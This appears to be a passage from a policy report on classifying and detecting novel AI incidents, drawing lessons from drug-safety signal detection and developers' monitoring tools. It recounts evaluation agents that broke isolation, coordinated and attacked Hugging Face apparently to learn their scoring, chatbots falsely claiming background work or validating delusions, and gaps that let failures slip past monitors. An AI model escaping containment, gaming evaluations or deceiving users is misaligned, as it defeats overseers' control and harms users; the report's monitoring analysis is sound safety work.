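| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | 15 days |
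| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model's deception of its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |

California's deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition for its own law.

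These categories mostly describe how bad the outcome was. Under the EU's definition, a death after bad medical advice and a death in a self-driving car both count simply as deaths. That is reasonable for deciding how quickly a company must report, but a regulator who wants to find a new kind of failure needs a second set of categories for how the harm happened.

A severity threshold also excludes most early signs of a new failure. Suppose the failure causes 60 incidents in its first month, and one in 30 is serious enough to report to a regulator. The regulator would receive two reports on average and have a 32% chance of receiving at least three. A voluntary scheme that accepted reports of any severity, but received them for only one in ten incidents, would get six on average and have a 94% chance of getting at least three. The voluntary scheme would also receive more background reports,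 so its advantage would be smaller in practice.

Only California's deception category clearly applies before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries formally monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but its editors can record only those that become public.

### AI agents that attacked another company

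In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with each other. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

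MIT's instructions require one subdomain per incident, and several would be defensible.

| Subdomain | Why it could apply | Incidents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Agents gained unauthorised access | At most 76 |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI carried out a cyberattack | 6 |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Agents acted against their developer's wishes | At most 8 |
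| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Agents were capable of the attack | At most 8 |
| Multi-agent risks | Hundreds of agents cooperated | Not on the database's list |

The last subdomain appears in a NIST presentation of MIT's taxonomy but not among the 23 listed on the AI Incident Database's page. A coder using the database's list would have no category for the agents' cooperation, which was among the strangest features of the case.

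Subdomain 4.2 or 7.1 would separate the attack from nearly all older incidents, but the broad domains would not. In domain 7, it would join 261 incidents, almost all of which involved AI that was not capable or reliable enough, whereas this attack was a problem partly because the agents were too capable. These two kinds of incident call for opposite remedies, so combining them resembles MedDRA's grouping of overdoses with underdoses.

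The causal taxonomy might do better. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users have it, so an attack during a developer's own evaluation would probably count as pre-deployment. Only 22 of the 988 incidents had that label. Intent is harder to label, since the agents apparently meant to break in but OpenAI did not intend for them to do so.

One question on CSET's form shows how a category can contain an outdated assumption. The question is whether the incident happened during a developer's test in controlled conditions, such as an isolated computer system. According to the accompanying note, these tests are less likely to expose outsiders to harm. In this case, the supposed isolation failed, so "yes" would be accurate only as a description of the planned test. An annotator who answered "yes" without comment would make the incident look safer than it was.

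GMF's closest common label for a technical failure is probably "unsafe exposure or access", which annotators had confirmed in 47 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database. Annotators could also create a new label, such as "unauthorised cooperation between agents". It would appear only once, but anyone reviewing the newest labels would see it.

The attack might not meet either law's threshold. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the EU's reporting duty covers high-risk systems, a legal class that may not include agents in an internal test. California's deception category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were being evaluated on cybersecurity rather than deception, so whether the category covers the attack depends on how a regulator reads that exclusion and judges the risk.

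An attack this large was noticeable without a statistical test. Categories would have mattered more for any smaller incidents that preceded it. If coders had classified one under cyberattacks, another under security vulnerabilities and a third under lack of robustness, an investigator would have struggled to find all three. The number of agents would not have helped either, because a database could record the actions of 1,200 agents as a single incident.

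### Psychological harm from long chatbot conversations

The second example built up through many separate cases. Popchanovska and colleagues mention a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and another brought by a teenager's parents against OpenAI. After criticism of ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, OpenAI changed how the chatbot answers questions about personal challenges and added reminders to take breaks.

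MIT's taxonomy already had a subdomain for part of this problem. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it. But a chatbot conversation that encourages self-harm could also count as exposure to toxic content, which includes harmful advice. If the chatbot confirms a user's delusions, a coder might choose "false or misleading information". If its safeguards stop working late in a long conversation, "lack of capability or robustness" also fits.

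Suppose 12 such cases arrive. If coders put them all under overreliance, which had at most 40 incidents in July 2026, that subdomain would grow by at least 30%. If coders instead divided them evenly among the four subdomains, the three cases in each would increase robustness by about 1%, misinformation by about 3%, and overreliance by at least 7.5%. Even the increase in overreliance would be easy to miss.

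Consistently filing these cases under the right subdomain would make them easier to find, but it would not necessarily separate them from older cases. An incident in which someone trusted a chatbot's advice once in an emergency could also be filed under overreliance. These cases are more unusual in that the harm developed over weeks or months of conversation, but neither GMF nor MIT's domain and causal taxonomies has a field for how long the person had been using the system.

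The lists of harms also had a gap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found no dedicated field for psychological harm in either the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. MIT rated ten types of harm in its June 2026 pilot. It has since added three to its tracker: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns knowledge and belief. The additions are useful, but they came after the lawsuits. The tracker also rates each incident separately, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the scale does not capture diffuse harm that builds up across many events.

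Legal thresholds would exclude many of the milder cases. A suicide could meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes indirect causes, though the reporting duty would also have to cover the chatbot. Growing dependence or a temporary delusion would probably not qualify. None of California's categories naturally fits a death after a conversation with a chatbot, unless a regulator interpreted "loss of control" very broadly.

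### Categories from theory and categories from incidents

Both examples could be awkward cases in an otherwise suitable taxonomy. Popchanovska and colleagues provide broader evidence, though it concerns responses to incidents rather than the failures themselves. They extended an MIT list of 23 subcategories, which had been compiled from 13 existing frameworks. To do this, they collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them.

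Across all three databases, the nine added subcategories received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. The researchers explain that some additions only divide existing subcategories more finely, so the original list already had a place for some of these responses. Two of these additions, for investigating an incident and for training or supporting people, account for 3,222 of the 9,629 labels, or a third. Another new category, for switching off or restricting a system, also overlaps with the original list.

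The more serious omissions were actions by courts, regulators and markets, along with companies' denials. Legal and regulatory actions appeared in 34% to 45% of the classified articles, depending on the database. The original list covered measures that an organisation can plan in advance, so it left out actions imposed from outside, such as lawsuits. News coverage probably exaggerates this gap, since journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about internal repairs.

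With the longer list, only 67 articles (about 1%) received no label except "other", but the researchers had built the list from the same collection of articles. Their categories also covered the responses in 50 further articles. This is better evidence, although some of those incidents also appeared in the original collection.

MIT's domain taxonomy could have a similar weakness, because it also draws on published frameworks. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, it organises 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Such a list can include dangers that have not happened yet, which helps in catching novel failures. But it can also divide imagined risks more finely than common failures. Socioeconomic and environmental harms have six subdomains, while all ordinary reliability failures share one. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found no more than three socioeconomic and environmental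 incidents in any year.

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy of future risks can be adapted to records of past incidents. One practical way to do this is to keep the empty categories and split those with many incidents. For example, the robustness subdomain could separate failures in unfamiliar conditions from failures to follow instructions, if coders could tell them apart.

Technology-based categories become outdated in a different way. In Sidhu and colleagues' example, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy from before transformers. GMF's open lists avoid this, but its counts still reflect an earlier period. The most common confirmed technologies are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50) and convolutional neural networks (47). "Transformer" is among the five most common labels only for technologies that annotators guessed rather than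 confirmed. Updating a technology-based taxonomy would not be enough, because most current chatbots use transformers, and if nearly every new incident has the same label, that label is no more informative than "other".

### The case for more detail

Agarwal and Nene argue that existing databases record too little detail and use formats too different to combine. When they compared the databases in 2024, AIAAIC had no field for the people affected, while the AI Incident Database had none for the system's name, technology or purpose. They propose a standard form with 30 fields, including four about the submission. Six of the fields were missing from both: the software version, the severity and cause of the incident, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

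The software version may be the most useful field to add for detecting new failures. Without it, an analyst can't tell whether a problem began with an update, or compare versions the way drug-safety analysts compare products. But someone has to supply the version, and news stories about AI may include it even less often than drug reports include the brand.

Agarwal and Nene also propose a taxonomy for critical digital infrastructure, such as telephone networks and power grids. It has six types of incident, including network disruption and predictive maintenance failure, and four causes: misconfigured AI, maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human error. The extra detail covers failures that the designers expected, so it would help a telephone company compare familiar faults. But the attack on Hugging Face would probably be classed as a "security breach" caused by a "security vulnerability",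 just like an ordinary break-in.

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes going further, with 45 "disorders" in nine chapters, modelled on manuals of human disease. Each disorder has diagnostic criteria, suggested treatments and ways to measure the outcome. It divides "hallucination", the usual word for an AI system's false statements, into several disorders. Some come from faulty retrieval of information, others from misreading the user's request or from misaligned goals.

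The strongest argument for this division is that different failures need different remedies. Improving a search system will not fix errors that come from misinterpreting the question. A sudden increase in retrieval failures could also go unnoticed in the total for all hallucinations. Detailed criteria might also make classification more consistent, as the proposal argues they did in psychiatry after a new diagnostic manual, DSM-III, was published.

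However, a user usually sees only the false statement, and several of these disorders could produce the same one. Telling them apart requires records from inside the system. By its own account, the proposal may divide some problems too finely and others not finely enough, and its list was compiled with help from language models and without expert consensus. The proposal does not yet include a test of whether different people would choose the same disorder for the same incident.

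The proposal also compares new classifications to the periodic table, which helped chemists predict undiscovered elements. Mendeleev could leave gaps for those elements because his table was arranged by underlying regularities. A list of disorders compiled from past incidents has no such gaps, so it can name known failures more precisely but doesn't indicate which failures are missing.

### Keeping several taxonomies side by side

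The AI Incident Database chose not to adopt a single official taxonomy. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, its introduction to CSET's labels, explains that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause difficulties because they determine what companies must do.

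Using more than one taxonomy can help reveal novel failures, because an incident may look ordinary in one and unusual in another. The attack on Hugging Face would be one of hundreds of incidents in domain 7, but one of a few dozen incidents that occurred before deployment. Combining labels narrows the search further. MIT's 24 subdomains and 27 causal combinations make 648 possible pairings, though nobody has to choose from a list of 648. With 1,600 incidents, each pairing would average only about 2.5, so the pairings are better for finding similar cases than for monthly statistics.

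Testing AIAAIC's 69 subcategories in addition to MIT's 24 subdomains would raise the threshold for statistical significance modestly, from about 2.9 standard deviations to 3.3. The work of assigning labels has been a bigger obstacle. In 2024, an analyst could have compared the CSET and GMF taxonomies on at most 188 incidents, no more than a quarter of the database, because the rest lacked labels from at least one of them.

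Language models have made it much easier to apply new taxonomies to old incidents. Mylius built MIT's classifier partly so that researchers could do this and combine databases that had used different taxonomies. Researchers who combine databases also need to remove duplicates. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one of their three databases, which did little harm to their study of responses. In a search for new failures, however, three records of one widely reported incident could look like three separate cases.

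## How far does the drug-safety evidence carry over to AI incidents?

The drug-safety studies mostly supported counting by narrow terms and grouping only those that mean nearly the same thing. The arithmetic behind this approach applies to any kind of report, but the approach also depends on having a large number of reports, each about one patient and at least one named product. AI incident databases rarely meet those conditions.

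### Far fewer reports

EudraVigilance holds over 31.2 million reports, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). These describe about 17.9 million cases, because many reports are follow-ups. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports on authorised medicines in 2025, or around 400 for each of the 4,525 active substances in the public version of the database. The AI Incident Database was adding about 49 incidents a month in mid-2026, or fewer than 600 a year. At that rate, it adds about as many incidents a year for all of AI as EudraVigilance receives reports for one or two average active substances.

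The table illustrates this at three levels of detail. It divides the roughly 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker, and 49 new ones a month, evenly among the categories. The thresholds keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at or below 5%.

| Categories | Stored incidents in each | New incidents in each, per month | Incidents needed for a flag | Excess over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 229 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
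| 24 | 67 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

A small database benefits from coarser analysis mainly when coding is inconsistent, as the table shows. If coders put every case of a new failure under one heading, four cases in a month are enough with 500 categories, whereas seven categories require about eight. If coders divide the cases evenly between two narrow headings, both schemes need about eight. With three or more headings, the broad scheme needs fewer cases, provided that they all still fall within one broad category.

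People can also read every incident in a small database. At 20 minutes each, 49 incidents a month would take about two working days. Nobody could do this with EudraVigilance, where the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 of which the agency had validated. While AI databases remain small, their categories are probably more useful for finding similar earlier cases than for statistics. This is a reason to record narrow labels, even if nobody tests them.

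### What counts as one incident

A drug report describes a suspected reaction in one patient, whereas an incident in the AI Incident Database groups all the news reports about an event. By October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Grouping the reports avoids counting an event again for each news story, but one incident can still represent one victim or many thousands.

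*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* illustrates the problem using incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model found two matching incidents in the database for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Three more of the 12 were safety tests.

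By contrast, most of the OECD monitor's matching entries for the United States were duplicates or general stories. After the researchers removed them, the eight entries for 2024 came down to one individual case, and the 77 for 2025 came down to three.

Merging repeated failures can hide a signal too. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to record repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. This keeps a catalogue readable, but analysts who count only the original incident would count forty cases of a new failure as one.

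Merging variants into one incident weakens narrow categories most, because they are good at collecting repeats of the same failure. In the scheme with 500 categories, four separate cases would raise a flag, but one incident with three variants would not. Merging therefore favours coarser analysis, unless the database also stores the number and dates of the variants. Storing the number of news reports and the estimated number of victims in separate fields would also help, because analysts could then choose which to count.

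### Which systems to compare

Disproportionality analysis compares one medicine with others. For AI, the equivalent of a medicine could be ChatGPT, the GPT-4o model that powered it, one update to that model, or a hospital's installation of it. The choice matters because a problem with one update may last only days.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users complained that the model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots over a whole year would heavily dilute that week's reports. Comparing versions could isolate them, but existing databases rarely record the version.

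Sidhu and colleagues explain that proposed reporting forms differ in the information they collect. The European Commission's template covers software versions and serial or batch numbers. The OECD's framework focuses more on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems were interacting. CSET wants technical documentation, such as the "model cards" in which developers describe their models. The Commission's template would be the most useful for comparing software versions, and the OECD's for comparing the settings in which systems are used.

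Separating incidents by product also leaves fewer in each category. Ten products and 24 kinds of failure make 240 combinations, which would average about 0.2 incidents a month each. To compare products, an analyst may therefore have to use broader categories of failure or count over longer periods.

Even with plenty of reports, comparing products with each other would miss a failure that affects them all equally. If delusions account for 5% of the reports about every chatbot, each chatbot has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1, however serious the problem is. An analyst has to compare chatbots with other kinds of AI or with their own past reports to find it.

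### News coverage and growing use

Doctors and patients report drug reactions selectively, but journalists choose which AI incidents to cover based on what will interest their readers. Self-driving cars offer a way to measure the effect of this selection, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. California recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

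The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays raised this to at most 0.20, which could easily be chance. The researchers also used each series to classify the months into phases, such as rapid expansion, and the two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may be because the database included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, news reports were a poor guide to how many collisions were happening.

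News databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. News outlets may report the first case of a strange failure but probably not the fiftieth, so the count can level off while the harm continues to spread. This makes counts less reliable at every level of detail. It also makes detailed records of the first few cases more important, since those may be the only cases that reach the database.

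Drug-safety analysts compare shares of reports, which partly avoids the need for usage figures. But comparisons of AI incidents over time have to allow for rapid growth in use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots.

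Growth in use raises counts in every category, which causes more false alarms when categories are broad. If every kind of incident doubled but no new failure appeared, the chance of at least one flag in a month, with the thresholds in the table, would be about 98% with 7 categories, 75% with 24 and 3% with 500. The lack of figures on use is therefore a reason to prefer finer categories. An analyst who needs broad ones can test each category's share of all incidents rather than its count, since shares don't change when everything doubles.

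### AI systems change faster than human organs

MedDRA's term "Hepatitis B" describes the same disease in 2026 as it did in 1999, and most medicines keep the same active ingredient for as long as they are on sale. AI developers, however, can replace a model in months. Categories based on technology are the most likely to become outdated as a result, and narrower ones usually become outdated sooner.

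Categories based on harm should last much longer, because people can be injured, wrongly arrested or defrauded whatever technology is involved. They can also be quite narrow without becoming outdated, and an AI database could borrow MedDRA's terms for injuries and mental illness. But harm categories can't show when a familiar harm has a new cause. Categories based on cause can, but they need more frequent revision. A description such as "ignored an instruction to stop" is likely to outlast one that names a component of the model, because it describes what the system did rather than how it was built.

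Even a category that keeps its name can stop working if the reports change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Its monitoring software derived 64 recurring themes from the text and could then raise an alert when a chosen theme became clearly more common.

The themes from the first 16 weeks, up to March 2023, already included the use of ChatGPT as a therapist. Posts about therapy became steadily more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the original theme never raised an alert, probably because it fit the later posts too poorly. With themes relearned from newer posts, the software could have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became widely discussed in public. The software relearned its themes only three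 times over the whole period, so keeping the categories current did not require constant revision.

In the study, a broader theme that combined medical and psychological advice would have raised the alert later than the therapy theme did. Correcting for tests on more themes usually changed the alert date by only a few weeks. Both results agree with the drug-safety evidence on dilution and multiple tests. But the researchers chose the therapy themes after they knew what had happened. Many of the posts also described good experiences, so this was a test of detecting a change in use rather than a harm.

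### Proposals for adverse-event reporting

Several proposals would make AI reporting more like drug reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for developers and users to report incidents after a model's release, and cites existing systems for vaccines, vehicles and aircraft. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with mandatory reports for a few narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. They warn that broad or vague requirements could discourage people from reporting or overwhelm the system with poor data. The voluntary reports are likely to matter more for novel failures, since they could include mild early cases that nobody had thought to define.

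Dai, Raji and colleagues propose collecting reports from the people affected by one particular AI system, then looking for patterns among them. They contrast two American databases. The consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. As far as the researchers know, though, the complaints have not led to wider enforcement. Officials who run the vaccine database instead look for reactions that are unusually frequent across all reports.

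Who runs such a system affects which comparisons are possible. A developer knows when it released each version and can look up further data, but it may ignore unwelcome findings. An outside organisation is more independent but usually knows only what the reports contain.

### A test for groups with too many reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for this kind of database. The method identifies groups of people who appear in the reports more often than expected. If a group makes up 10% of a system's users but 50% of the reports, its ratio is 5. The analyst chooses a minimum ratio, such as 2, to allow for groups that report more readily than others.

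The method checks for a signal after every report. Ordinary tests would produce more and more false alarms if an analyst repeated them this often. One version of the method avoids this by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. For each group, the gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds offer no expected profit unless the group exceeds the minimum ratio, so a large fortune is evidence that it does. The analyst flags a group when

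money ≥ number of groups / acceptable chance of any false alarm

For a group with 10% of users and a minimum ratio of 2, the benchmark is 20% of reports. With the largest bet the method allows, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and each other report multiplies it by 0.8. If half the reports come from the group, the money grows by an average of about 20% per report. With 29 groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the gambler needs £290, which takes about 31 reports. With 500 groups, the gambler needs £5,000, which takes about 47 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of its bets as reports arrive, so it can take longer.

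The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and applied three versions of the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version and the minimum ratio, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 20 April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, partly because the vaccine was not authorised for the younger boys until May.

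A second experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt. Applicants were divided into 115 groups based on race, sex and age. With a minimum ratio of 1.2, the betting version needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag its first group, depending on who was assumed to report. With a minimum of 1.8, it needed 4,629 to 16,425. When people in worse financial health were more likely to report, the test flagged a group sooner, but that group was usually less severely affected.

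If two groups have the same ratio, the method flags the larger one sooner. This favours broad groups, as long as the harm affects everyone in them about equally.

The researchers in the myocarditis test had already selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test shows how quickly a system could identify who is affected by a known problem, but not how quickly anyone could discover an unknown one. The framework also explicitly excludes catalogues such as the AI Incident Database. It requires reports about one system and figures on who uses that system.

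An analyst could apply a similar test to types of failure, using each category's past share of reports in place of a group's share of users. The software in the Reddit study did essentially this with its themes. Each category would still need a long enough history under a stable definition.

### How to test an AI taxonomy on past failures

Drug-safety researchers could compare levels of detail because they had reference sets. AI databases date individual incidents, but a reference set needs the date when people recognised each *kind* of failure. The Reddit study effectively supplies one entry, and a useful comparison would need dozens.

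Candidates include invented legal citations, emotional dependence on chatbots and GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The compilers would briefly describe each failure and date its recognition by the same rule, such as the first public acknowledgement by a developer, court or regulator. They should search court records, developers' statements and user forums as well as incident databases, without looking at how any taxonomy classifies the failures. Otherwise, the list would favour failures that existing categories already made visible.

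Next, researchers would reconstruct what an analyst could have seen on each date. They would use the version of the taxonomy then in force and only the reports already in the database. The limit on reports matters because delays can be long. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars.

Coding the old reports with a current language model could spoil the test, because the model's training data may describe the failure. The model might label an early case as emotional dependence when a coder in 2023 would have filed it under "other". An older model would be safer, as would human coders who don't know which failures are on the list.

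The researchers could then count the same reports at several levels of detail, for example with MIT's 7 domains and 24 subdomains, AIAAIC's 69 subcategories and a few hundred clusters based on the text. They should allow the same number of flags at each level, such as 20 a year, because a level with more flags will catch more failures by luck. For each failure, they would record whether a flag appeared before the date of recognition and, if so, how long before.

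They would also need to check that the flag was informative, because a rise in "lack of capability or robustness" might coincide with almost any failure. They could give the flagged reports to readers who don't know what the failure was and ask them to describe what is going wrong. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen dates would show how many apparent successes were coincidences.

The number of failures on the list limits what the test can show. Suppose the list has 30 failures. Both levels detect 9 of them, only the fine level detects another 9, and only the coarse level detects another 3. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. With 60 failures and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

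## How should AI developers monitor for behaviour that no category describes?

A company that runs a chatbot can search far more text than any public incident database contains. For one research project, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to Shtefai's *OpenAI Deployment Simulation*. A company can also record which model version gave each answer.

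Every record in an incident database exists because somebody noticed a problem and described it. A company's logs are mostly ordinary conversations, and nobody has marked the few bad ones, so the company has to find the failures before it can sort them.

Logs also leave out much of what happens after a conversation ends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of one incident may be spread across several organisations, such as a cloud provider and the maker of an app built on the model. Some diffuse harms become known only when the people affected report them. Internal monitoring therefore can't replace outside reports.

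### Scoring conversations against a list

Developers usually start with a policy that lists unacceptable behaviour. They collect examples of each kind and train a classifier on them. The classifier then scores every new conversation in each category and flags any score above a threshold.

Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies arrange such classifiers in layers. Fast filters screen users' messages and the model's answers. Slower classifiers that use more compute re-examine the exchanges that the filters flag. Other monitors periodically review stored logs and can find failures that the fast filters miss.

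With a fixed list, a fast classifier can block an answer before the user sees it, and stable definitions let a company compare this month's count with last month's. But a fixed list handles unforeseen failures even worse than an incident taxonomy does. Someone coding incident reports has to file a strange one somewhere, if only under "other", whereas a classifier gives a strange conversation a low score in every category, so it looks like the harmless ones. The conversations that fit no category then make up nearly all of the company's traffic, which is too much for people to read.

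Tests before release have the same limitation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and treats monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate methods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

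### What the 38.3% figure measures

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in these services. Sidhu and colleagues cite this finding as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring.

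| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents from monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues recorded who raised the alarm in these incidents, but not whether the problem had happened before. Many of the incidents may have been familiar faults that nobody had yet built a monitor for, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The figure is good evidence that monitoring was incomplete, but little evidence of how many failures were new.

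The monitors tracked measures such as processor use, response times and failed requests, and weren't designed to judge a model's answers. One raised an incident if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A fluent but false answer would not trigger it, because the request would still succeed.

In a smaller sample of severe incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output (10.7% poor answers and 3.8% faulty content filters), which users often had to report themselves. The other incidents were ordinary software problems, namely slow or unavailable services and failed deployments.

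AI developers could copy how Chen and colleagues built their categories. Two researchers derived categories from 40% of the severe incidents, then labelled another 20% to see whether new categories emerged. They used the remaining 40% to measure how well they agreed. A company could repeat the second step every few months with fresh conversations. If the people labelling them keep needing new categories, the classifier's list is incomplete.

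### Letting conversations form the categories

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) creates categories after analysing the conversations. A language model first writes short descriptions of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done. Software then turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into *k* groups, a number the analyst chooses. It starts with *k* points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average position of its conversations, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model names and summarises each group. Clio also arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to requests for help writing a dark comedy.

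Health departments similarly search emergency notes for new topics, but Clio's language models can summarise a long conversation first. The groups Clio finds depend heavily on what these summaries describe. Suppose a chatbot falsely promises to keep working after the user leaves, in 300 conversations about essays, spreadsheets and holidays. If Clio groups conversations by task, the 300 will be scattered across dozens of groups, and no group's name will mention the promise. If the summaries describe what the assistant did wrong, the 300 will resemble each other and probably form a group.

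The number of groups matters too. The table assumes a million conversations, groups of average size, and a failure whose cases all resemble each other.

| Number of groups | Conversations in each | A failure with 300 cases | A failure with 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% of one group | 0.4% of one group |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% of one group | 4% of one group |
| 10,000 | 100 | About three whole groups | 40% of one group |

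A failure that makes up 3% of a group is unlikely to influence the group's name. Clio's levels don't solve this, because they merge the smallest groups into larger ones but can't split them. An analyst who doesn't know how common a failure is should therefore run the grouping with several values of *k*, the number of groups.

According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, to protect users' privacy. With that minimum, analysts would never see the 40 cases even if they formed their own group. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would need about 5 million conversations to reach 50 cases. Minimum report counts in drug safety have the same drawback, though they exist for a different reason.

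### Asking what went wrong

A later method from OpenAI looks for failures directly, without a list of what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to judge past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused it. They explain the problem, rate its severity from 0 to 7 and quote evidence. Software then groups the explanations.

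In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. No single reply in that conversation looks wrong, so a classifier that scores one message at a time would probably miss the pattern.

Sheahan acknowledges that most of the failures also broke the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. But its rules were broad. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro and got code that deleted entire rows without a warning or a backup. Another asked about an earthquake and got confident details of a different one. Both answers broke the rule to consider uncertainty, so counting failures by rule would have grouped them together. In these examples, open-ended review mostly added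 useful detail about failures the rules already covered, and found little that they missed.

The reliance on users' moods also leaves large gaps. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation. Suppose this happens in 10% of conversations. Those conversations would then contain only about 18% of all violations:

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18

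A user who enjoys flattery, or who is glad that a chatbot agrees with a delusion, may show no change of mood. One of Sheahan's examples was caught partly by luck. ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and the judge flagged the conversation only because the message described its sender as distressed.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the groups for three models. The groups matched differences that users had already complained about or praised, such as GPT-5's less conversational tone. This shows that the method can detect real patterns, but not that it can find unknown ones. Newer judges also agreed more with human experts about which conversations contained failures and how severe they were. Failures were more common in the test set than in normal traffic, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in everyday use.

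### Replaying old conversations with a new model

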